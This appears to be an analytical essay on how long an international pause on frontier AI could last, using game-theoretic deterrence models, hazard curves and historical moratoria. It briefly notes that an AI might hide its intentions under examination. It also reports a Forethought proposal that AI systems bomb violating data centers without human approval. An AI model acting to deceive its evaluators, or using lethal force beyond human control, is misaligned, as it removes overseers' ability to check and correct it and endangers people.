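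How fast the risk rises also depends partly on how the parties design the pause, since they can limit how many chips accumulate during it. Forethought suggests banning new AI chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. It isn't sure this is the safer approach, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, but it leans toward starting with the hardware ban because adding chips later is easier than destroying them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favors building more chips, partly because inspectors can physically guard them and partly because developers could then use safer but less efficient algorithms.

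Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If every new chip were tracked, the hidden stock could not grow, so inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

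But that first search might miss many chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Even a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. A long pause therefore depends heavily on the research restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposal on which Barnett bases his analysis.

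No inspection system would stop a government from withdrawing openly. Friedman accuses *AI 2040* of mistaking "technical legibility" for "political feasibility." Even if a government can see that its rival is complying, it may decide that the deal no longer suits it.

For secret violations, the trend to watch is the ratio of the number of chips a violation needs to the number in the smallest hidden facility that inspectors reliably find. If this ratio falls during a pause, cheating is getting easier to hide and the hazard from it probably rises. If it grows, the optimists about monitoring are probably right. Researchers already estimate how fast the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, and governments could measure the smallest facility that inspectors reliably find by hiding test facilities and sending inspectors to look for them.

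If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, inspectors who can find a 10,000-chip facility at the start of a pause would have to find one with about 40 chips five years later. If research restrictions slowed the decline to a factor of 1.5 a year, they would have to find one with about 1,300.

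## Pauses limited by how fast a rival can catch up

A rival could use hidden chips to catch up with a country that has paused. If that is the main threat to a pause, the pause can last about as long as the rival needs to catch up. The leading country couldn't pause for much longer without losing its lead, so a promise to do so is hard to believe.

### Pausing alone

In the simplest case, the leading developer pauses on its own. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a frontrunner that uses some or all of its technological lead to take extra precautions before going further. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and is unlikely to become a permanent ban. It ends when a competitor catches up. A clear case for caution might persuade that competitor to pause too, but the pause would still end as more developers reached the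 same level. Bostrom says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a small number of months.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about a pause by the United States as a whole. It puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and from algorithms that American researchers found first. During a halt, the United States would stop producing stronger models to distill and new algorithms to adopt.

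A one-sided pause that lasted the full year would use up the whole lead. To keep a three-month lead, the government would have to end the pause after nine months.

The estimate assumes China does not steal the best American models. If it stole them on the first day of the pause, the catch-up time would be close to zero. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, and it thinks a pause spent on security could enlarge the American lead.

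### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint by the economist Li Gan, turns this reasoning into a model. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. In the simplest version, its own research moves at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader halts, the gap G shrinks at the rate

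dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, the follower closes it after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt is u = δG₀/a. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace moved at speed a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by that lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which is 1 when there is no diffusion and rises as u grows.

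A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9. At the start, diffusion would supply 80 percent of the follower's progress. The follower would slow down as it got closer because there would be less left to copy, and by the end it would be moving at a fifth of its original speed.

Gan infers the importance of diffusion from the AI Futures Project's estimates, not from direct measurement. With a four-month lead, the same twelve-month catch-up time would require diffusion to supply 94 percent of China's progress, and with an eight-month lead it would require 58 percent. If China depends much less on American work than this, a one-sided pause could last only slightly longer than the lead.

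The full model lets research speed up as compute grows and AI systems improve. When it is fitted to a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Either change would extend a one-year pause, but by much less than a year.

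A leader could also slow down sharply instead of stopping. In the model, a leader that spends about 0.9 percent of its compute on improving its systems, compared with 50 percent at full speed, never loses its lead. But an unrestrained follower then spends nearly four years developing dangerous systems close behind it. In Gan's simulations, the probability of an AI catastrophe was 72 percent under such a slowdown and 29 percent under a twelve-month halt devoted to safety research.

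### When both sides stop

A joint pause can last longer than twelve months because neither country falls behind while both comply. The second country's participation helps mainly by making this longer pause possible. In the same simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent with a twelve-month joint pause, only slightly lower than with the one-sided halt, but 7 percent with a 24-month joint pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can protect the world from the other's systems. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

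Either country could still advance in secret. The response window is the time the other has to respond before the secret advance becomes decisive. When the follower cheats, Gan measures this window as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The leader's visible lead stays the same throughout the pause because both countries' official systems are frozen, but a secret program that starts later catches up faster because it has more compute. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles once a year because compute has diminishing returns. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

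An inspection system that is fast enough on the first day can therefore become too slow later, even if its speed doesn't change. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret program. At the start, that leaves the leader two months to spare. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors found the program.

### The price of deterrence

Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on what they gain from it. Gan assigns each country the same payoffs, in arbitrary units:

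| Outcome | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and gets no answer | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

The numbers come from assumed payoffs and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth 4, which the two split evenly unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

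A country gains more by cheating than by complying if the cheating succeeds. If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheater is back in a race, which is worth 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

Let m be the monitoring intensity, the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover an ongoing secret program. They discover it within a window of w months with probability 1 − exp(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

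2.5 ≥ 3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − exp(−mw)).

This rearranges to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, so monitoring must be at least 0.383/w. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed for deterrence.

With a twelve-month window, a 32 percent chance that inspectors find a secret program in time is enough to deter cheating, because under the model's payoffs the risk of ending up in a race outweighs the potential gain. This is a much lower standard than the aim of *AI 2040*, which Astral Codex Ten describes as an agreement that is impossible to cheat. It also offers much less protection, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

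The other limit is how much monitoring the countries will accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and a country joins only if the agreement still leaves it better off than racing. Cooperation gains each country 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. Even this much monitoring would have only about a one-in-two chance of exposing a secret program begun on the first day before it succeeded.

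When the response window is 6.89 months, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence equals the maximum the countries will buy. With a shorter window, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

### The example runs out at month 18.9

Gan applies these conditions to a proposed 36-month pause. Cooperation is *supportable* at a given date if both countries would accept the monitoring and then comply, provided each expects the other to comply.

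| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Monitoring needed, per month | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but an agreement with the monitoring needed to do so would be worth only 0.70 to each country, compared with 1.0 for racing.

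The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

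Safety research extends the agreement without changing the catch-up time. In the model, the follower normally learns half as much about safety as the leader. If the agreement makes it learn as much as the leader, the simulations suggest that the risk of the joint pause falls by about a third, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then slightly less attractive, both countries will pay slightly more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Verifying the research also costs money, but the agreement still lasts longer than in the original example if the cost of monitoring rises by no more than 27 percent.

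The figure for cheaper monitoring partly reflects the 36-month term. After month 31.8, less time remains in the pause than the follower needs to catch up. A secret program started then could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. In a five-year pause with half-price monitoring, the ordinary limit would apply instead, and solving the model's equations puts it at about three years.

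An approaching end date could protect a shorter pause in the same way. With the original monitoring cost, a two-year pause would have only about five months left at month 18.9, too little time for the follower to catch up. The model does not calculate what the countries would do in those last months.

### What "supportable" leaves open

The 18.9 months are the period in which an agreement is supportable, and a treaty could end before or after that. It could fail early because a race remains an equilibrium throughout. If each country expects the other to advance, advancing is its best choice, however good the monitoring is. A treaty could also outlast the period if governments were slow to notice that it no longer served their interests.

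The payoffs are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, which matter a great deal. Under the catastrophe risks from the paper's own simulations, a race is so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting than respond to its rival's cheating by racing, which removes the threat that holds the agreement together. After six months of safety research, racing is safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. On these assumptions, the pause would be least stable at the beginning.

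The 6.89-month limit also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen systems is decisive, so it matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance as a military advantage. In the example, if the follower cheated from the first day of the 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. If all that counts is who finishes first, a follower like this one has little reason to cheat.

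The fall in catch-up time is much more certain than the point at which the agreement stops being worthwhile. As long as compute keeps growing while capabilities stay frozen, a secret program that starts later needs less time to reach the frontier. The decline hardly changes when Gan doubles the assumed length of the full-speed transition from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts, with the catch-up time after two years rising from 5.74 to 5.80 months.

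### The five-year pause in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* would need an agreement to last far longer than the one in the example. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. The halt is planned for 2035 through 2039, but Rodriguez and Cox note that under the plan it could continue indefinitely if researchers still cannot make more capable systems safe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen describes spreading the development of superintelligence over "many years, maybe a decade or so," instead of one year.

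Taken at face value, the example implies that this pause would stop being supportable in late July 2036. If the pause collapsed then, its duration in months would be min(L, 18.9), the fixed wall described earlier. Neither demanding 60 months nor including an option to continue past 2040 would make it last longer than 18.9 months.

*AI 2040* differs from the example in ways that could lengthen or shorten the time a rival needs to catch up. The example freezes AI when it can automate software engineering. *AI 2040* freezes it at a later stage, when research in the model is ten times as productive for the same compute, so a secret program could advance faster.

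The two countries would also be more alike. Forethought points out that the plan makes all algorithms public and lets China nearly catch up in compute. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. If the two were equal, a country that cheated would take the lead immediately, without first having to catch up. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a program at the start of the pause would need twelve months to build such a lead, but no agreement can be sustained if it would need only six.

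A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement described an extreme version of this problem, in which both governments learn of an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on hidden chips. The deal would then survive only if each government refused to use the algorithm, even though it knew the other could use it secretly.

Slower growth in compute helps the plan. In Gan's example, compute quadruples every year, whereas the plan's supplement, as Forethought quotes it, implies growth of 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. To illustrate the effect, we can put those rates into the formula for equal countries and keep everything else the same, including the twelve months needed for a decisive lead at the start. The pause is then supportable for about 22 months if compute doubles each year and about 60 months if it grows by 26 percent. On these assumptions, the plan could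 last its five years only if compute grew at the lowest rate in its range.

### Threatening to destroy the chips

The AI Futures Project calls the plan's threat against data centers "mutually assured compute destruction." Each country would also use chips that need regular encrypted "continue" messages from its rival, which could stop sending them if it found cheating.

The model does not include this threat, but it can be extended to illustrate how the threat would make discovery worse for a cheater. Normally, a cheater that inspectors discover returns to a race with a payoff of 1.0. If it instead lost its compute and ended up with a payoff of 0, deterrence would require mw to reach only ln(3.2/2.5), or about 0.25, and the critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to 4.4. In the original example, with its unequal countries and fast-growing compute, cooperation would then be supportable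 until about month 31. If the countries thought the threat had only a 50% chance of being carried out, the limit would be about month 26.

Making the threat believable is much harder. A country that discovers cheating can race and get 1.0, so it will choose destruction only if it values destruction at more than 1.0. But if both countries value the outcomes alike, the cheater also values destruction at more than 1.0, so destruction is a milder punishment than a race. The threat can deter more than a race does only if the countries value destruction differently or bind themselves to carry it out.

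Forethought doubts the threat partly because fear of retaliation, which prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence, would here prevent the punishment that the plan needs. China would have another reason to hold back, because mutual destruction would cut its compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. Each country would keep some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. So that neither country can choose to hold back, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems act without human approval to bomb the data centers of a country that breaks the agreement.

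Unlike restarting a race, destroying the cheater's data centers could still work after the cheater had pulled ahead, but only if it happened before the cheater finished its AI or copied it to safety. Forethought worries that even a few days' delay could be too long, because the cheater could move its algorithms out of the data centers and send troops to defend them. If a secret advance became decisive in two weeks, deterring it with the threat of a race would take about 15 times as much monitoring as either country would buy in the example.

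Governments would also need to agree on what counts as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes the monitoring and the stalemate over compute in detail but has no real decision procedures. Those procedures could matter as much as the technology, because time spent arguing over the evidence would delay the leader's restart. In Gan's example, a one-month delay before the leader restarts brings the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

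A third AI power would make the threat even harder to organize. Forethought imagines a case where Europe catches up and puts some of its data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not stop a European breakout alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centers that only China could reach, even though China might be working with Europe.

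### From a limiting date to a survival curve

Nobody knows the true monitoring cost or how much governments value winning, so the limiting date is also unknown. If the pause collapses when that date arrives, the survival curve slopes down gradually, as it does for any unknown deadline.

In the model, uncertainty about the cost of monitoring creates such a curve because the critical window is proportional to that cost. In the example, the follower's catch-up time at month 12 is 8.61 months, or 1.25 times the critical window. Cooperation is therefore still supportable at month 12 if monitoring costs less than 1.25 times the assumed amount. S(12) is the probability that the cost is below that level, given that it is low enough for a pause to begin.

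Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of the true monitoring cost follows a bell curve. The cost is equally likely to be above or below Gan's figure, with a 10 percent chance of being more than double it and a 10 percent chance of being less than half. Monitoring then has a 15 percent chance of costing too much for an agreement to start. Among the pauses that do start, 78 percent are still supportable after one year, 43 percent after two and 13 percent after three.

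The next table converts these probabilities into expected calendar delay, in months. Its last column adds a constant hazard of 0.3 per year for collapses unrelated to the rivalry, such as a change of government. None of the figures include the protection that an approaching end date might give.

| Nominal length | Limit known to be month 18.9 | Limit uncertain | Limit uncertain, other causes added |
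|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| 24 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| 36 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
| 60 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 16.0 |

Extending the pause from 24 months to 36 adds nothing if the limit is known, but adds about three months on average if it is uncertain, because the limit may turn out to be later than expected. The fourth and fifth years together add less than a month.

The hazard rises over time even though the model contains no random shocks. In the second column of delays, a surviving pause has about a 1.6 percent chance of collapsing each month during the first half-year and about a 12 percent chance each month by the end of the third year. The longer a pause has lasted, the more likely it is that monitoring is affordable, which lowers the risk of collapse, but with these numbers the shrinking response window raises the risk by more.

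## If a pause grows more secure the longer it lasts

A pause might become politically more secure with age, even as chips accumulate and rivals catch up. After a few years, a pause has an agency that enforces it, officials whose jobs depend on it and voters who are used to living without new frontier models. If these changes outweigh the growing temptation to cheat, the collapse hazard falls with time.

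### How a brief pause could become permanent

Bostrom worries that a moratorium meant to be brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban" and that nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence. He suggests hyperbolic discounting as one mechanism, in which people discount steeply over the next few moments but only mildly over the distant future. Someone who has resolved to swim may still balk at the cold water. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, people may likewise think "not today," and do the same on every later date.

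For example, suppose the risk of launching feels like a loss of 10 on the day, the later benefits are worth 15, and people give anything after today half its value. Launching today is worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, so they wait. Launching next year is worth half of 15 − 10, or +2.5, so they sincerely plan to do it then. A year later, they make the same calculation and wait again.

The other mechanism does not depend on such an inconsistency. If the people with influence are never very old or very sick, they can wait a few decades. By then, a new group in the same position has replaced them, with its own reasons to wait.

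In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 percent. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire, though they need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as AI that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual labor. Regulations strict enough to work like a ban would count even if nobody declared a pause. His estimate concerns effective delay and allows for the chance that no restrictions ever begin, so it can't be read as a point on a survival curve.

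Matthew Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default. If they require proof that a new system is safe, developers may be unable to provide it for decades, since an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. People who fear for their jobs or prefer things as they are might also support an extension. The "dry tinder" that builds up during a pause also makes governments more reluctant to end it. Forethought thinks this buildup will tempt them to cheat. Both could be right, because a government might fear an open restart and still be tempted by a secret one.

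These arguments are mostly about renewal, and a habit of renewing leads to a permanent ban only if collapses are rare. Suppose governments renew a two-year pause nine times out of ten. If the pause could never collapse, it would last 20 years on average. With a constant collapse hazard of 0.1 per year, the average falls to 6.9 years, and with a hazard of 0.3 per year, it falls to 3.0 years.

Some evidence suggests that policies are hard to remove once adopted. *How long do policy changes matter* describes a study of more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums since 1900. Policies that barely passed should otherwise resemble those that barely failed, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adoption. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. More than 40 percent of the narrow winners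 were therefore in operation after a century, which implies a hazard below 1 percent a year if the hazard was constant. An AI pause is probably much less secure than that, because a foreign government can end it without winning a vote.

### A danger to some and a goal to others

Bostrom and Matthew Barnett both treat a pause's durability as a danger. Bostrom counts the people who die waiting for medicine that superintelligence might provide, and in his models the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

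Advocates of a long halt want it to be durable. Bostrom cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. David Manheim, replying to Matthew Barnett, said he wanted a moratorium to lead to permanent restrictions on any system that nobody can rigorously show to be safe. Supporters and opponents of a long halt could agree on the survival curve and still disagree about whether a pause should have an end date.

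### The Weibull curve with k below 1

The table below uses a falling hazard with k = 0.5 and a = 1.67 years, which gives the same average collapse time as a constant hazard of 0.3. The numbers are illustrative, and delays are in years.

| Nominal length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 2 years | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 years | 2.59 | 1.72 |
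| 10 years | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 20 years | 3.33 | 2.87 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The falling hazard is very high in the first weeks, then drops to 0.39 per year after one year and 0.17 after five. Only 46 percent of pauses survive their first year, but 85 percent of those that reach the end of year five survive year six. Every pause with a finite term therefore gives less expected delay than under the constant hazard, but long extensions keep adding delay. A second decade adds about six months, compared with eight weeks under the constant hazard. Expected delay reaches 95 percent of its ceiling only at a nominal length of 37.5 years, compared with ten years under the constant hazard.

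Renewing a pause also becomes more valuable the longer the pause has lasted. A two-year extension at the end of year five adds an average of 1.7 years, while a new two-year pause would last an average of 1.0 years.

People who believe in entrenchment may not accept such a dangerous first year and may simply expect the ordinary risk to fade. If the hazard started at 0.3, halved by year ten and fell to a third of its starting level by year twenty, the ceiling would rise from 3.33 to 5 years. A pause planned for five years would last, on average, only about two months longer than under a constant hazard of 0.3, but one planned for twenty years would last more than a year longer.

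The shape of the curve makes a large difference for an agreement without an end date. The *AI 2040* estimate of a 48 percent chance of failure within ten years implies a ceiling of 15 years if the hazard is constant and 47 years if k = 0.5. Setting k to 0.5 also raises the implied chance of failure in the first three years from 18 to 30 percent, so early failures would be the first sign of which curve was right.

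### Entrenchment and sorting

A falling hazard doesn't prove that pauses get stronger with age. Some pauses may be fragile from the start and others sturdy. The fragile ones would collapse first, leaving a growing share of sturdy ones, so the average hazard would fall even if no individual pause changed. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on mortality, credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 that a population's hazard can fall even though each individual's hazard is constant.

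*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) applies the idea to anything that seems more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. When an object of unknown sturdiness survives, observers learn that it is probably sturdy, but the object itself may not have changed. The same calculation therefore applies to both a group of different pauses and a single pause whose hazard nobody knows.

For example, suppose a pause is equally likely to have a constant hazard of 0.1 per year or a constant hazard of 1. Its survival curve is the average of the two:

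S(t) = ½ exp(−0.1t) + ½ exp(−t).

| Time since the start | Chance that the pause is still in force | Chance that a surviving pause is the sturdy kind | Average hazard among survivors, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 year | 64% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 2 years | 48% | 86% | 0.23 |
| 3 years | 40% | 94% | 0.16 |
| 5 years | 31% | 99% | 0.11 |
| 10 years | 18% | over 99.9% | 0.10 |

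The average hazard falls by four-fifths in five years and then levels off near 0.1. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) states the general result that the hazard of a mixture of two constant rates always falls toward the lower rate.

Entrenchment could produce the same survival curve if every pause started with a hazard of 0.55 and became more secure at the right rate. Whether entrenchment is the cause hardly matters for a pause that has already lasted five years without help, because its chance of surviving a sixth year is the same either way. It matters a lot, however, if somebody can support a pause in its early years.

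Suppose the parties could rule out collapse for the first two years of a ten-year pause, perhaps by putting up large deposits that they would lose by leaving. Under entrenchment, if protected years strengthen a pause as much as ordinary ones do, every pause would have a hazard of 0.23 when the protection ended, and expected delay would rise from 3.7 years to 6.9. Under sorting, no fragile pauses would collapse during the protected years, so half of the pauses would still be fragile when the protection ended, and expected delay would rise to only 5.3 years. The deposits would therefore add twice as much delay under entrenchment as under sorting.

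The prospects for a second pause after a collapse also differ between the two cases. If pauses entrench, the new one starts again with a hazard of 0.55. But if the first pause was fragile because of the countries involved, the second probably will be too. In the example, 87 percent of pauses that collapse in their first year are the fragile kind.

Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from survival times alone, since a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce every Weibull curve with k below 1. Ord says they would have to inspect individual cases closely or repeat the experiment on the same object. There may only ever be one serious AI pause, so they probably can't repeat the experiment. Close inspection would mean checking, for instance, whether the enforcement agency's budget and staff are growing or whether chip companies have found other customers.

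Political scientists face the same problem with young democracies. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) separates democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive only because circumstances have been favorable. Economic development, the type of executive and the type of authoritarian past affect whether a democracy consolidates, but only recessions are associated with the timing of an unconsolidated democracy's fall. A country's authoritarian past is fixed before its democracy begins, so that part of the result looks more like sorting than entrenchment. Svolik also finds that earlier studies greatly underestimated the risk of early reversals and overestimated that of late ones. Forecasters could make the same mistake with an AI pause if they used a single average hazard for every year.

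### Why uncertainty favors a longer term

If the hazard could be either 0.1 or 1, using the average, 0.55, in the constant-hazard formula badly underestimates the chance of a long pause. Delays are in years.

| Nominal length | Expected delay using the average hazard, 0.55 | Expected delay with either 0.1 or 1 | Share of that delay from the sturdy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.77 | 0.79 | 60% |
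| 2 years | 1.21 | 1.34 | 68% |
| 5 years | 1.70 | 2.46 | 80% |
| 10 years | 1.81 | 3.66 | 86% |
| 20 years | 1.82 | 4.82 | 90% |
| No limit | 1.82 | 5.50 | 91% |

Extending the pause from five years to ten adds about 14 months of expected delay, whereas a calculation using the average hazard gives only about 40 days. The extra years add almost no expected delay if the pause is fragile, because it will probably have collapsed before they begin, but they are likely to add delay if it is sturdy. Negotiators who don't know whether the pause is fragile or sturdy should therefore choose its length mostly on the assumption that it is sturdy, unless demanding a longer pause has significant drawbacks of its own.

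This follows from the curvature of exp(−ht). The average of the survival chances under different hazards is always at least as high as the survival chance under the average hazard. Ord points out that the same mathematics underlies Martin Weitzman's 1998 argument that uncertainty about which constant discount rate to use makes the effective rate decline over time.

The estimate depends on which average the forecaster starts with. The sturdy kind of pause lasts ten years on average and the fragile kind one, so the average lifetime is 5.5 years. A constant hazard with that average would give a ten-year pause 4.6 years of expected delay, which is too high. Compared with a constant hazard with the same average lifetime, uncertainty lowers the expected delay from any finite term, though later extensions still add more delay than they would under the constant hazard.

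With a wider range of possible hazards, expected delay may have no ceiling. Ord considers a constant hazard that could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. If the maximum is 1 per year, each doubling of a long pause's nominal length adds about eight months of expected delay. Expected delay would still have a ceiling if the hazard couldn't fall below some positive minimum. Ord also warns that these averages depend almost entirely on durations far beyond anything in the data. A case for a hundred-year pause would rely on such durations, though the case for a ten-year pause in the example above doesn't.

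The sturdy case also accounts for most of the unwanted delay for anyone who wants only a short pause. In the example, a pause without an end date lasts 5.5 years on average, and about three-quarters of that time comes after the second year. Someone who thinks two years is the right length should insist on an end date that is hard to change.

### Competition

Bostrom expects competition among several developers to prevent indefinite procrastination. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

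In his comparison, a pause by one government can last longer than one by a leading company. A government pause that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one adopted after a mass movement against AI has stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. An international ban is the most likely to become entrenched, because tight enforcement would prevent AI development from continuing elsewhere. Without it, development would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret programs. A hazard that falls over time is therefore most plausible for the strictest agreements, which are also the hardest to get.

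Matthew Barnett's essay makes a similar point, despite his high estimate for an indefinite pause. He notes that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and that a country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban than a tax haven does. He expected that developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with the amount of compute that cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban raised hardware production costs by 1,000 percent, he thought ordinary hardware progress might cancel the increase within a decade. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that maintaining an indefinite pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. A commenter on *Deconfusing pauses* saw only two ways to make a moratorium last indefinitely: stopping scientific and technological progress in general, or keeping all people and computers under constant surveillance.

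The two halves of Matthew Barnett's argument are consistent if the hazard falls at first and rises later. Politics could protect a pause for ten or fifteen years while breaking it gets steadily easier.

Sorting can offset some of this growing danger. Ord shows that even if every object's hazard rises as a power of its age, the average hazard can fall in the long run if there is enough uncertainty about the size of that hazard. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, and the compute available to a cheater may grow that way.

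To illustrate, we can add to the mixture above a competitive hazard that starts at 0.02 per year and doubles every two years. The total hazard falls from 0.57 at the start to about 0.20 just before year four, then rises to 0.74 by year ten. The expected delay from a ten-year pause is 2.9 years, down from 3.7 without the competitive hazard. Extending a five-year pause to ten years still adds about seven months of expected delay, but extending a ten-year pause to twenty adds only about 11 days, compared with 14 months without the competitive hazard. If enforcement could hold that hazard at 0.02, the second decade would add more than ten months.

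## What past moratoria and agreements show about durability

Governments and scientists have halted contested activities before. How long those halts lasted gives some evidence on whether a pause becomes more or less likely to collapse the longer it lasts.

| Moratorium | Stated length | Time in force | Ending | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | One year, renewable | 2.8 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Collapse |
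| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Until scientists understood the hazards better | 7 months | Graded safety rules took over | Replacement |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | Until the government had a new policy | 3.2 years | Case-by-case review took over | Replacement |
| Commercial whaling, since 1986 | No end date, review by 1990 | Almost 41 years so far | None | Still in force |

### The nuclear test moratorium

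In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year once talks on a test ban began, and to renew the halt yearly if the talks went well. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. After two more Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

Eisenhower extended the American commitment to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse, promising only to give notice before testing again. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. The halt lasted another twenty months on these looser terms, even though France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

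On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. President Kennedy later counted more than 40 Soviet tests in two months, accused the Soviets of having prepared them in secret, and said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

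Before that, there was little evasion. Physicists at Los Alamos ran a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, which released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. The experiments didn't restart the arms race, so they don't count as a collapse.

This ending fits two of the hazard shapes. The Berlin crisis looks like one of the random shocks that a constant hazard represents, while the secret preparations suggest a hazard that rises over time. Soviet weapons designers had nearly three years to accumulate ideas they could not test, and the reward for breaking the moratorium presumably grew as those ideas accumulated.

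### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. One kind might have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own guidelines in June 1976.

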